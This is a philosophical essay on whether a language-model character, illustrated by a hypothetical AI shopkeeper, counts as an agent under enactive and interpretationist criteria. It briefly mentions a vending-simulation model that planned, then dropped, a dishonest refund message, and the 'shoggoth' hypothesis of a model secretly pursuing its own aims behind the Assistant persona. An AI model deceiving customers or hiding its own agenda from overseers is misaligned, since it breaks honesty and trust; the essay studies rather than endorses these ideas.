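Keeling and Street's main reply is that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They think it arises in the conversation, as the user and the model each build up a picture of the other, and that it can continue there whichever servers do the processing. Suppose a user tells the shopkeeper in setup A that a delivery got lost, and five messages later the shopkeeper asks whether the supplier has replied. The question depends on the earlier message, even if one reply was generated in Virginia and the other in Texas. Keeling and Street compare this continuity to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that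 several men fill in turn. They regard a character as merely potential if a model could voice it but no conversation has yet brought it out. Their argument that a character in a conversation has a mind is stance-based, because it depends on treating the character as a real pattern in behaviour.

On Chalmers's thread view, too, the thing we talk to can outlast any one piece of hardware. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which a surgical procedure separates employees' memories of work from their memories of home. One body then has two streams of memory, much as one model can serve many conversations. The post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison to an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real virtual object that a shopper can rely on, even though computers around the world may store and display it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*,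 considers it futile to search for the interlocutor's physical location.

Birch's opponents seem to have the better argument about persistence, because later replies do depend on earlier ones in the ways that Parfit's account requires. But the shopping cart also persists, and it does so because Amazon's software saves and restores it. The cart does nothing to sustain itself. So Birch could accept that threads persist and still deny that they meet the individuality condition.

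### Recognisable characters

Some evidence for lasting characters comes from how easy they are to tell apart. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated a social network whose users were five open-weight models from different companies, each with 20 to 32 billion parameters. They took 43 personas from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and put each persona's name, short biography and up to five old posts into a system prompt. One persona, ImmortalEmpyrean, was an analyst of the agent economy with a passion for "visibility strategies". The researchers rotated the personas among the models so that different models voiced the same character.

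They then trained simple classifiers on the word and letter patterns in 145,090 posts and comments. Given a text from outside its training data, one classifier identified the right persona 32.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for guessing. Another identified the right model 92 percent of the time. For example, GLM-4 often wrote "beautifully captures", and Gemma often wrote "stop trying".

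The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because picking one of 43 personas is harder than picking one of five models. Another of their tests allows a fairer comparison. They averaged the texts for each pairing of a model with a persona and checked which other pairing was most similar. In 92 percent of cases, it was the same model voicing a different persona. If every model voiced every persona, each pairing would have 214 others to match, 42 of them with the same model, so a random match would share the model about 20 percent of the time.

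This suggests that vocabulary would change more when a character is handed to a very different model than when one model switches characters. That is a difficulty for Keeling and Street, who say continuity fails if the new model can't faithfully continue the character. But the shopkeeper could lose its favourite phrases and still remember the lost delivery, and we couldn't tell from word patterns whether it remembered.

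In this experiment, the simulator also gave the agent a summary of its recent activity and a one-line reminder of its persona at the start of each turn. So the results show that characters stay fairly distinct with regular prompting. They don't show whether characters would stay distinct without it.

Without such reminders, a character may change over a long conversation, which researchers call persona drift. Keeling and Street think a character can drift gradually and still be the same character, since a child who grows up is still the same person even though a good description of the child's psychology would not predict the adult's behaviour. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, can change a character so abruptly that they would consider calling the result a new character.

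The individuality condition depends on whether anything in the character counteracts the drift. A bacterium, for example, replaces damaged parts of its own membrane. But if the shopkeeper becomes steadily ruder until the operator adds a reminder to be courteous, the operator has done the repair. *The Artificial Self*, an essay on how AI systems model themselves, proposes that incoherent self-models are unstable but that many stable ones probably exist. Even if this is right, the stability could come from training rather than from anything the character does to maintain itself.

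Something can sustain itself without being recognisable, and the reverse is also possible. Two bacteria that have just divided may be impossible to tell apart, yet each maintains its own membrane. Almost everyone in London can recognise the chimes of Big Ben, but the clock depends on a team of clockmakers to keep it running. A classifier detects differences between outputs, and we can't infer from those differences whether the processes behind the outputs depend on each other.

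### The shopkeeper's notes

In setup C, the shopkeeper's conversations produce notes, and the notes shape the next morning's conversation. This seems like the kind of network the definition requires. We can check by asking what would happen to each part without the other.

If the operator deletes all the notes overnight, the timer still starts a conversation in the morning, and the system prompt supplies the name, the thrifty manner and the target of 40 items. The shopkeeper has forgotten that 12 items are due, but it is the same character and goes back to work. If the operator switches off the timer instead, the notes remain on the disk indefinitely. The notes and the conversations can each continue without the other, and the operator pays for the server whatever the shopkeeper does.

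The shopkeeper therefore fails the individuality condition in setup C. It also fails in setups A and B, where the earlier replies in a conversation help maintain its manner, but the system prompt would restore that manner if someone deleted the replies. The notes add memory, and on the thread view they might join separate mornings into a single thread. That would make the shopkeeper last longer without making it self-sustaining.

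A small redesign would make the case much harder to judge. The operator could remove the name, manner and target from the system prompt, leaving them only in the notes, and have the program delete any line that the shopkeeper hasn't rewritten for a week. The character would then disappear if it stopped renewing its notes, and it could renew them only in conversations shaped by those notes. This resembles the runner, whose habits fade unless she keeps practising them.

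Tomczyk says that designers always set the boundaries of artificial systems, and here the operator did choose the deletion rule. But the operator would no longer decide which lines survive, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow that an individual's development may depend heavily on others. A stronger objection is that the runner's habits change her brain and body, whereas the model's weights, which contribute most to producing the shopkeeper's words, stay the same. The force of this objection depends on whether a character's habits must reshape the system that produces them or only the notes that specify which character it voices. The 2009 definition does not settle this, because it leaves open what kinds of processes can make up the network.

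The operator could test the redesigned shopkeeper by adding a line to its notes saying that it enjoys insulting customers. If the shopkeeper deleted the line and went back to being courteous, and did the same after other kinds of tampering, this would be better evidence of self-maintenance than a recognisable style. It would not be conclusive, because post-training makes most models polite. The test would be better if it used a harmless quirk that training does not favour, such as always quoting prices in pairs.

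### The user and the character as one individual

Barandiaran and Almendros agree with Keeling and Street that the user helps to create the character, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They compare talking to ChatGPT to an imaginary conversation with an absent friend, except that the words on the screen are real. In their view, the user supplies part of the conversation partner, and there is no agent on the other side. One could also treat the user and the character together as the individual.

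Tomczyk defends a similar view about people and their tools. She counts a person and an artefact as a single system if they continually affect each other, as when someone works through a problem with a computer program. She argues that this system, though not alive as a whole, meets all three conditions of the 2009 definition because the living person in it does. She leaves entirely artificial systems for separate treatment. She also discusses Fred Cummins's reply to the kitten example. The kitten doesn't act when its mother warms it, but if we treat the cat family as one system, the movement comes from inside the system and all three conditions hold.

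A shop owner who consults the shopkeeper in setup A all day, follows its advice and reports back would form such a system with it. But the owner does all of the self-maintenance, and would still eat, sleep and run a shop without the shopkeeper, which produces no more text without the owner. The pair may well be an individual, but it doesn't follow that the character is one.

The pair's boundary is also a point of tension, because Tomczyk lets an observer's research interests help decide where a system ends, while the 2009 definition required self-made boundaries to avoid relying on observers. If a person is added to the table, pen and lamp, the "workplace" has a living part too. Tomczyk's requirement of continual mutual influence excludes the table and the lamp, but perhaps not the pen, since what a writer has just written affects what she writes next.

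The same requirement rules out pairing the operator with the shopkeeper in setup C much of the time. The operator may not look at the shop for weeks, and during that time the shopkeeper has no living partner through which it could meet the condition.

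## Norms of its own and being the source of action

If the operator comes back after a few weeks and finds the shelf empty, the shopkeeper has failed at its job. The 2009 enactive definition counts this failure only if the standard is the shopkeeper's own. It also requires the shopkeeper to be the main source of changes in how it and the shop interact. Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as a precondition for both conditions, so on a strict reading the shopkeeper already fails both. The two are still worth judging separately because people who apply this definition to language models disagree about them.

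### Four standards for one refund

Suppose a customer asks for $5 back because her chocolate arrived melted, and the shopkeeper politely refuses. At least four standards could apply.

| Standard | Where it comes from | How the refusal counts | What failing does to the shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The developer | Probably a failure, since raters tend to prefer fair treatment | Nothing, because training is over |
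| Character description | The operator, and the many texts about shopkeepers behind it | A success, being both courteous and thrifty | Nothing, though it may seem out of character |
| Instruction in the prompt | The operator | A gain of $5, unless the customer never returns | Nothing, unless the operator steps in |
| Conditions for continuing to exist | The system itself, if it has any | Neither | It would cease to exist |

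The training objective looks the most like something inside the machine, but training ended before the shop opened. In pre-training, the program computes an error for each token, −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if P was 0.5 and 3.0 if P was 0.05. The program then adjusts the weights to make such errors smaller. When the shopkeeper writes to the customer, there is no correct next token to compare its words with, and nothing computes an error.

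Barandiaran and Almendros describe the text a trained model produces as "purpose-structured" and "purpose-bound". It has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the training data, and fine-tuning keeps it within bounds that people find acceptable. They deny that the purpose belongs to the model. ChatGPT does not risk falling apart if it answers badly, and others set its goals, so it fails their normativity condition.

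### Why the standard has to be the system's own

A stopped clock is broken as a timekeeper but fine as an ornament, and nothing in the clock itself determines which standard applies. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, call such standards derived, because they depend on a designer, a user or a social setting. Derived standards are also very easy to find. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, point out that even a bottle lid solves the problem of preventing spills, once an observer has chosen that problem.

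It is difficult to find a standard that no observer chose. The philosopher David Hume argued that facts about what a thing does never imply what it ought to do. Barandiaran and Egbert borrow a reply from Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible. In their example, communication would be impossible if everyone lied all the time, so truthfulness is a norm of communication. Similarly, a bacterium ought to take in sugar because it would soon cease to exist otherwise.

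They built a simulated cell to make this precise. It has a simple metabolism and can swim up a chemical gradient. In the viable region of its possible states, the metabolism can keep going under present conditions. In the precarious region, the cell is still alive but tends to die unless its environment changes. They use "normative field" for the change that would return the cell to the viable region, and the cell follows a norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with that change. Most older models had a single boundary that the system must not cross, which made it hard to represent a failure the system could recover from.

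A modified shop shows how this could apply to software. Suppose the shopkeeper had to pay $10 a day for its server out of the shop's profits. With 40 items on the shelf the shop makes $12 a day, and with 28 it makes $7. At 28 items it loses $3 a day after paying for the server, so with $30 in the bank it has ten days left. The shop is then in the precarious region and needs to make at least $3 more a day, so the shopkeeper would follow the norm by restocking. Telling the shopkeeper that it will go bankrupt, as Claudius's prompt did, would not create this norm unless someone or something enforced the bankruptcy.

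The profits sustain the whole shop, including the server and the bank account, so the norm may belong to the business and not to the character. An enactivist might also object that the operator arranged the bill, but that objection seems weak, since a bacterium did not arrange its need for sugar either. In setups A, B and C, the question of whose norm it is does not arise, because the operator pays regardless.

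The candle flame is a problem here too, since it also needs wax and oxygen to continue. If that is enough for a norm, a flame fails when the wax runs out. Barandiaran and Egbert distinguish establishing a norm from following one. They could say that a flame has conditions of existence but no normative behaviour, because it does nothing that would tend to bring it more wax. Critics who find it absurd that a flame could fail at anything will ask why conditions of existence do establish a norm in a bacterium.

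Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that a rival account of natural norms, the evolutionary one, is the mainstream view. On this account, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a heart ought to pump because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped. Training resembles selection in that it keeps changes that lower the error. An evolutionary theorist could therefore say that parts of a language model have proper functions and can malfunction, even though the model does nothing to sustain itself. Barandiaran and Egbert reply that selection favoured the heart because pumping already did something for the animal, whereas training keeps a change because it lowers a number the developer chose, whether or not it helps the network persist. But this reply only works for someone who already thinks that norms come from persistence. The disagreement about whether the training objective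 gives a model norms is therefore partly a disagreement about where a heart's norms come from. Even on the evolutionary account, the norm would belong to the model, and no training run selected for this shop's target of 40 items.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, reach the enactive verdict by a different argument. They grant that language models, like bacteria, compress detail into higher-level variables that guide what happens next. But in their view, developers engineer a model's dynamics to fit an external objective, while a bacterium's dynamics serve its own maintenance. One of their examples is *E. coli*, which turns down the genes it uses for respiration when it gets warmer, because warmth usually comes before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed that pattern, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response to warmth. The experiment is closer to training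 than it first appears, since outsiders arranged the conditions under which the population changed, but the bacteria had to survive, whereas a network in training has to score well.

### A forum post that reached the opposite verdict

In 2022, an applicant to a training programme in AI safety research posted an answer to a question about applying a favourite definition of agency to a language model. The applicant chose the 2009 definition and judged each condition as if the other two were met. The applicant found individuality debatable and saw the strongest case for normativity, arguing that training gives a model the goal of finding the most likely continuation and that the system itself generates this goal because the network's parameters encode it. The applicant concluded that the model fails the asymmetry condition, because any output results from a chain of inputs that starts with someone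 outside.

Barandiaran and Almendros reach nearly the opposite verdict, finding a clear failure on normativity and partial success on asymmetry. The verdicts differ partly because the post infers where a norm comes from based on where it is stored. A thermostat stores its setting, but the householder chose it. It is also doubtful that the weights store the objective. Training adjusts them to lower the error, but the formula for the error stays in the training program.

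The argument also depends partly on the assumption that the other conditions are met. That assumption is a reasonable way to isolate one condition, but on the enactive view a system's norms follow from the particular way it maintains itself. If we suppose only that a language model maintains itself somehow, we still don't know what it needs, so we have no reason to think that predicting text is one of its norms.

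### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Barandiaran and Almendros also observe that language models can often find a mistake in an earlier answer when asked, but never "realize" it unprompted. They take this as a visible sign that the model has no standard of its own.

"Never" is too strong, although later research supports a weaker version. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected an error much less often in their own output than when the same error came from an outside source, such as a user. For Claude Sonnet 4 this blind spot was 41.4 percent, where 100 percent would mean that it never corrected in its own output what it could correct in someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the average across 14 open-weight models was 64.5 percent, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 percent.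 So the models apparently could recognise most of these errors but didn't start checking. On one set of mathematics problems, words that signal a correction were nearly three times as common after an outside error as after the model's own.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, are an apparent counterexample because they write things like "Wait" without anyone adding it, but much of this reflection changes little. *FoE* (2026) distinguishes true corrections from refusals to correct and from "fake" corrections, which change the wording but continue reasoning from the original error. It found that reflection fixed only a very small share of errors, and that true corrections became less common when the model went on to further solutions after its first. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought* (2025) reports that reflection after an answer was mostly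 shallow, but that eliciting fuller reflection fixed 69.3 percent of the cases in which self-correction had failed. Training on good examples may not be enough to close this gap. In *First Try Matters* (2025), two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were trained on varying proportions of reflections that turned a wrong answer into a right one, and higher proportions did not make the models better at correcting wrong answers.

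A model that changes its answer when prompted to reconsider has not always recognized an error. If it could tell which of its answers were wrong, it would rarely change right ones. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), a cue to reconsider raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. It turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones, but it also turned 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. On crosswords, 5,380 answers improved and 5,004 got worse.

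Current models are more capable than most of those in these experiments and may do better. In the vending simulation, the model already revised a plan in its reasoning without being prompted. It had planned to tell Bonnie that her refund had gone through, but dropped the plan because this would be dishonest.

The research also suggests that the setups would differ. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that mistakes accumulate when no person is checking, and at 98 percent reliability per step, a 50-step task has a 36 percent chance of finishing without a mistake. In setup B, an order that was too large appears as a stock reading of 100. This error reaches the model from outside, and models catch such errors more often than their own. In setup C, the mistake may be in the shopkeeper's own notes, which the program puts at the start of a new conversation. The model might treat these notes as outside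 text or as its own, and which it does is worth testing.

Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict does not depend on the claim about errors, however. Their main argument is that ChatGPT has nothing at stake and that others set its goals. A model that caught all its mistakes would still be judging them by the operator's target or the developer's idea of a good answer, just as a spellchecker finds errors using a dictionary that someone else compiled. A system also does not need to notice its errors to have norms of its own. If a bacterium follows a chemical that triggers its sugar sensors but that it cannot digest, it has gone wrong by its own standard even if it never turns back. A better record of self-correction would therefore remove one piece of their evidence but would not change the verdict.

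### Reacting and changing the terms

Asymmetry concerns where changes in the interaction come from. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected two simple tests for it. One test is based on who supplies the energy. A bacterium powers its own swimming, but a gliding bird takes nearly all its energy from the wind and steers with small wing movements, and gliding still seems to be something the bird does. The other test is based on statistical influence, meaning whose changes come first and predict the other's. This test has trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, because gravity and air dominate both descents apart from a split second at the edge.

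Their own answer is that an agent changes the terms of the interaction. They write it as

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two lines are symmetrical, with each side changing in response to both. The asymmetry is in the third line, where the system changes some of the conditions, p, during a limited period T. By pushing off from the rock, the diver replaces the conditions of standing with those of free fall, and can then fall without further effort. The system doesn't have to change the conditions all the time, and in an extreme case it only needs to be able to break off an interaction.

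In setup B, a price is a condition of this kind. If the shopkeeper raises water from $2 to $3, customers buy fewer bottles every day from then on, even if the shopkeeper does nothing more. Cancelling a supplier and politely refusing to keep haggling are other examples.

ChatGPT without tools has much less of this. Barandiaran and Almendros describe it as passive. A prompt pushes it, and it rolls down a partly random path to the end of its reply. It has no internal state of its own to start from and no norms to guide it. But they grant it partial asymmetry because its output becomes its input, so the hundredth word of a reply depends on the previous 99 as well as on the prompt. Agent software extends this asymmetry by letting the model make plans, criticise them, use tools and store memories. They say the model can then partly escape the slope by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through.

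In a long conversation, most of what the model reads can be text the shopkeeper wrote. Suppose the shopkeeper's prompt in setup B is 500 tokens long, and in each round the shopkeeper writes 200 tokens and receives a reading of 50. After 20 rounds, the shopkeeper has written 4,000 of the conversation's 5,500 tokens, or about 73 percent. The amount of text is only a crude guide to influence, because one short message from the operator saying that the shop is closing would affect the shopkeeper more than everything it had written.

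The 2022 post's argument that every output traces back to an outside input is too strong, because people's actions also trace back to outside causes, and someone who answers a ringing phone still acts. On the 2009 account, the test is whether the system changes the terms of an interaction once it is under way.

### Two ways to measure influence

Information theory offers measures that could replace these impressions with numbers. The two measures below are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. H stands for uncertainty in bits.

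Transfer entropy from X to Y is the extra help that X's present state gives in predicting Y's next state, for someone who already knows Y's present state:

TE(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ)

Fuller versions use longer histories. Let X be the shopkeeper's price each day, normal or discounted, and let Y be the number of customers, many (a busy day) or few (a quiet day). News of a discount takes a day to spread, so the day after a discount is busy with probability 0.9, and the day after a normal price is busy with probability 0.1. The shopkeeper also responds to customers, offering a discount with probability 0.75 after a quiet day and 0.25 after a busy day.

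In the long run, half of all days are busy, and today's crowd alone does not help predict tomorrow's, so the uncertainty about tomorrow's crowd is 1 bit. Knowing today's price reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the transfer entropy from the shopkeeper to the customers is 0.53 bits. In the other direction, knowing today's crowd reduces the uncertainty about tomorrow's price from 1 bit to 0.81 bits, so the transfer entropy is 0.19 bits. On this measure, the shopkeeper influences the customers more than they influence it.

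If the shopkeeper instead sets its price by tossing a coin, customers still respond to discounts, so the outward figure stays at 0.53, but the inward figure falls to 0. The asymmetry increases because the shopkeeper has stopped responding to customers. A shopkeeper that never changed its price would score 0 outward, even if keeping that price was a sensible decision. The measure can also count the effects of a common cause as influence. If discounts always come the day before a public holiday, they will seem to cause crowds that are due to the holiday.

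Barandiaran and colleagues add that such statistics usually assume the pattern of interaction is stable over time and roughly linear. They also say that the diver and the falling person would be hard to tell apart without many nearly identical cases. This last problem is smaller for software, because an operator could run a simulated shop thousands of times under the same conditions.

Empowerment measures something else, namely how much a system *could* affect what it later observes:

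empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the system's action, and S′ is what its sensors register afterwards. I is the mutual information, the number of bits of information each gives about the other, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Suppose stock is at 28 and the shopkeeper can order 0, 4, 8 or 12 items. If nothing sells and every delivery arrives, the next reading will be 28, 32, 36 or 40. These are four distinguishable results, so the shopkeeper's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. It drops to 1 bit if the shelf only has room for 32, because the three larger orders then lead to the same reading, and to 0 if every delivery gets lost.

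Empowerment depends on which actions one includes and how far ahead one looks. It doesn't reflect what the system does with its options, so a shopkeeper that never orders anything has the same 2 bits as a diligent one. A high figure also doesn't imply much contact with the shop. In setup A, if a user agreed to type back whichever of 1,024 words the shopkeeper chose, the shopkeeper would have 10 bits of empowerment over its next input. Empowerment alone cannot establish asymmetry, because it leaves out how strongly the surroundings act on the system.

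Horibe and Suzuki regard empowerment as one of several objectives an observer can use to describe a system's behaviour, as if the system were pursuing that objective. They concede that the information-theoretic measures in their own framework are also external evaluations. A high empowerment score would show that the shopkeeper has influence, but not whether any of that influence serves a standard of the shopkeeper's own.

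### The verdict for each setup

The shopkeeper fails the strict normativity condition in all three setups. It passes the weaker condition in all three, because that condition is easy to meet: the shopkeeper's activity only has to be able to succeed or fail by some standard. For example, its advice in setup A and its orders in setup B can be good or bad for the shop.

In Setup C, however, the shopkeeper can write standards for itself. It might note that it should keep ten bottles of water in reserve for Fridays, and next week judge its stock by that figure. Nobody else chose the number, so in one ordinary sense the standard is its own. But the standard doesn't meet the enactive condition, which requires more than authorship, because the shopkeeper could run out of water on a Friday and still have everything it needs to continue. Those who find this too demanding can point out that people also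 set themselves trivial goals. The enactive answer would be that a person's goals belong to a network of habits and commitments that depends on them, and that the Friday note belongs to no such network.

The setups differ more on asymmetry:

- In setup A the shopkeeper has little of it. The user starts the conversation, supplies every fact about the shop and can leave at any time. The shopkeeper can steer by asking questions or declining a request, but it changes nothing in the shop unless the user acts on its advice.
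- In setup B it has partial asymmetry, and more than a bare chatbot. It sets prices and chooses suppliers, which changes how the shop and its customers interact. The operator still starts the loop and decides which tools exist.
- In setup C it has somewhat more again, chiefly because of the notes. They let one morning's conversation shape what the next will begin with. The timer adds less than it seems to, because the operator installed it, and it wakes the shopkeeper much as an alarm clock wakes a person. It would matter more if the shopkeeper could reset it, since it would then decide when it meets its surroundings.

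As with feedback, these verdicts concern the character because the choices of price and supplier take place in text in its voice.

### How the two conditions depend on each other

A tremor in Parkinson's disease comes from the patient's own body and changes how the patient interacts with things, but it isn't an action, because it follows no norm. Similarly, the shopkeeper that tosses a coin to set its prices is a source of change, but none of the changes is better or worse for it. When a doctor operates on a patient, the operation meets the patient's own norm of staying alive, but the doctor is the one acting. Each condition can therefore hold without the other. Agency requires both, and the system must change the interaction *because of* what it needs.

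*Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual* (Egbert, 2018) examined this link in a simulated robot. The robot's controller makes any pattern of sensing and moving more likely to recur each time the robot goes through it, so the patterns can maintain themselves, like habits. Egbert argues that some of these patterns qualify as autonomous individuals under the 2009 definition, and that they can adapt to changes in the environment in ways that help them survive. Suppose the robot has a habit of circling a lamp, and someone moves the lamp. The habit will persist only if the robot's movements shift to follow the lamp. That shift changes the robot's relation to its surroundings and meets the habit's own condition for continuing, so it satisfies both requirements.

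The study compares this adaptation with two kinds of swimming in bacteria. In metabolism-independent chemotaxis, receptors on the cell's surface control the swimming, regardless of how well the cell is feeding. In the metabolism-based kind, metabolism influences the swimming, so a bacterium can stop pursuing a chemical that no longer nourishes it. Both kinds usually benefit the cell, but the benefit helps direct the movement only in the metabolism-based kind. The shopkeeper's restocking responds to a stock reading and does not benefit the shopkeeper at all, so it is even less like metabolism-based chemotaxis than the metabolism-independent kind is.

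It is less clear whether the absence of such norms should also lower a system's score on asymmetry. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues counted the tremor as fully asymmetrical and excluded it on normativity alone. But one reason Barandiaran and Almendros give for calling ChatGPT only partly asymmetrical is that it has no norms of its own to guide the interaction. With enough control over its tools and its timer, the shopkeeper in setup C could in principle pass the asymmetry condition outright under the 2009 scoring, but the later reasoning would limit it to a partial pass however much control the operator gave it.

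## Prediction by attributed beliefs and goals

Stance-based criteria count a system as an agent if its behaviour is easy to predict from what it seems to want, even if it has nothing at stake. What it is made of and who chose its goals don't matter. The shopkeeper is much more likely to qualify under these criteria than under the enactive definition, but how likely depends on whether anything else predicts its behaviour equally well.

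### Real patterns

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and the state of the thing's parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, which is how we know without opening an alarm clock that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we work out which beliefs and goals the thing ought to have in its situation and expect it to act rationally on them. Someone playing chess against a computer normally takes the intentional stance. She doesn't know which instruction the program will execute next, but she expects it to take an undefended queen.

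Such goals may exist only in the mind of the observer. Dennett addressed this worry in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, where he argued that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the "bit map", which lists every element. Keeling and Street give the example of a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a group of five cells whose shape moves one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where it will be after 40 steps, we could calculate every cell on the grid 40 times, or just move the glider ten squares along its diagonal.

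The shop's records allow a similar comparison. Suppose an auditor has a year of daily stock readings and wants to record each day's order, which is always 0, 4, 8 or 12 items. Listing the orders takes 2 bits a day, or 730 bits. The phrase "order 40 minus the reading" has 26 characters, which take 208 bits at 8 bits each. Each exception adds about 11 bits, 9 to identify the day and 2 to give the order. With ten exceptions, the total is 318 bits, which is still shorter than the list, so the pattern is real even if it fails ten times a year. On this rough count, the same holds for up to 47 exceptions.

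That phrase, however, describes a rule and doesn't mention a goal. Attributing a goal is worthwhile only if it predicts more than the rule does. For example, after the supplier switches to cartons of six, the rule no longer predicts what the shopkeeper will do, but the goal still does once the shopkeeper knows about the switch. The goal also predicts that the shopkeeper will look for another supplier if this one closes, which the rule doesn't cover.

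### Three predictors of the next move

Suppose stock in setup B is at 28 and a delivery of 12 items has gone missing. There are at least three ways to predict what the shopkeeper will do next.

We could calculate the exact probability of every possible next token by working through the network's operations. But a model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations per token, or 28 trillion for a 200-token reply, and a person doing one operation a second would need almost 900,000 years. A second computer could do it in seconds, but only by running the model again, which wouldn't give us a shorter description of what the model does. On Dennett's view, a shorter description in terms of beliefs and goals would still capture something real, even for someone who could predict the output without it.

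We could also predict that the model will continue with whatever usually follows a passage like this one. This rule is good at predicting style, such as a polite greeting at the start of an email. To predict what the email will ask for, we have to consider what a shopkeeper in this position would write, which depends on what the shopkeeper wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) explains that the context limits which beliefs, desires and intentions the text's hypothetical author could have. With enough context, the rule therefore relies on attributed goals.

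Finally, we could attribute beliefs and goals to the shopkeeper directly. It wants 40 items and believes that 12 of them never arrived, so we predict that it will ask the supplier for the missing items or order them again. We can make this prediction in a few seconds, but we can't tell from it which the shopkeeper will do or what words it will use.

Attributing goals to a character doesn't always help explain what it says. Keeling and Street concede that if a user types only "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's tendency to continue text explain the pirate talk well enough. The shopkeeper's prompt is not much more detailed. The case for attributing goals to the shopkeeper gets stronger as the conversation includes more about suppliers, prices and unfinished business.

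### The argument that characters have minds

Keeling and Street use the real-patterns test to argue that, if interpretationism is true, it is plausible that characters have minds. Interpretationism is the theory that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly by attributing them to it. They don't defend the theory.

The predictions also have to be better than those of any rival explanation, and a game of Dungeons and Dragons shows why. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, who thinks things were better before bards came to court and snaps at Cadenza the Bard whenever he speaks out of turn. Callum plays Cadenza, who answers every question with a rambling treatise on the meaning of life. To predict how the Queen will take his next speech, Callum can use her desire for order at court, but not Roberta's brain activity. So the game seems to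 contain four minds, those of the two players and their two characters.

Two minds are enough, though. Roberta wants to keep the game going and has beliefs about what the Queen is like, and these predict everything that the Queen's own desires would. The explanation with two minds is simpler and covers more, including what happens after the players stop for dinner. If Cadenza started talking about the Navier-Stokes equations, Roberta might step out of the game to discuss the rules, which the Queen's psychology would not lead us to expect. The Queen may also share Roberta's sense of humour, which makes sense if Roberta is playing her. Keeling and Street conclude that there are strong grounds to deny that the Queen has a mind of her own.

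A conversation with a language model looks similar, so they have to explain why its character doesn't go the same way as the Queen. They consider who else could have the mind that explains the character's behaviour:

- The model could have it, as Roberta does. They reject this partly because several models can contribute to one conversation, and partly because a model seems to have no coherent psychology outside dialogues. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual dialogue format, it didn't write a poem. It continued with formatting data, as if the request were a line in a programming file.
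- The user could have it, like Chuck in the film *Cast Away*, who befriends a volleyball called Wilson. But Wilson moves only when something pushes him, so attributing feelings to him doesn't improve any prediction. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island and the two separately predicted Wilson's behaviour from his supposed feelings, there is no reason to think they would agree. Two users who disagree about whether the shopkeeper will grant a refund can ask for one, and whoever was wrong has to revise their picture of it.

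Having rejected both, they conclude that the character itself plausibly has a mind. They don't claim that it is conscious.

### Whether the difference from the game holds

This argument leaves out the possibility that the model plays Roberta's part without having a mind. We could say that the network represents a courteous, thrifty shopkeeper and produces what such a person would write. That predicts the email about the missing delivery just as well as saying that the shopkeeper wants a replacement, and it requires only one mind, the user's. Keeling and Street could object that we can't work out what such a person would write without thinking about the person's desires. But Roberta's beliefs about the Queen also include the Queen's desires, and that did not give the Queen a mind. If we decide whether the Queen has a mind by counting the minds each explanation requires, it seems we should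 decide whether the shopkeeper has one in the same way.

The comparison with Wilson, the volleyball, also proves less than its proponents need. Readers of a serialised novel can predict what the heroine will do, then check their predictions against the next instalment and correct them. She is very different from a volleyball, yet she has no mind, because the author's mind explains what she does. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe, and good predictions would not refute this, since make-believe can follow strict rules. Users' ability to check their predictions shows that they aren't simply inventing the character, but something else could still explain what the character does, as the author's mind does for the heroine.

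There is some evidence that a model's preferences can show up outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant working out the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, which the model likes, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, which it dislikes. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue it in the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time, a bias that the pre-trained model does not have.

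Marks and colleagues describe several views of what might lie behind the Assistant. On the "shoggoth" view, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On the "operating system" view, it is a neutral simulation engine, and all the agency belongs to the characters it runs. The "router" view lies in between. For example, a simple mechanism might keep switching to whichever persona holds the user's attention, even though no persona has that aim. Someone who knew only the current persona's goals couldn't predict the switches. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles which view is right.

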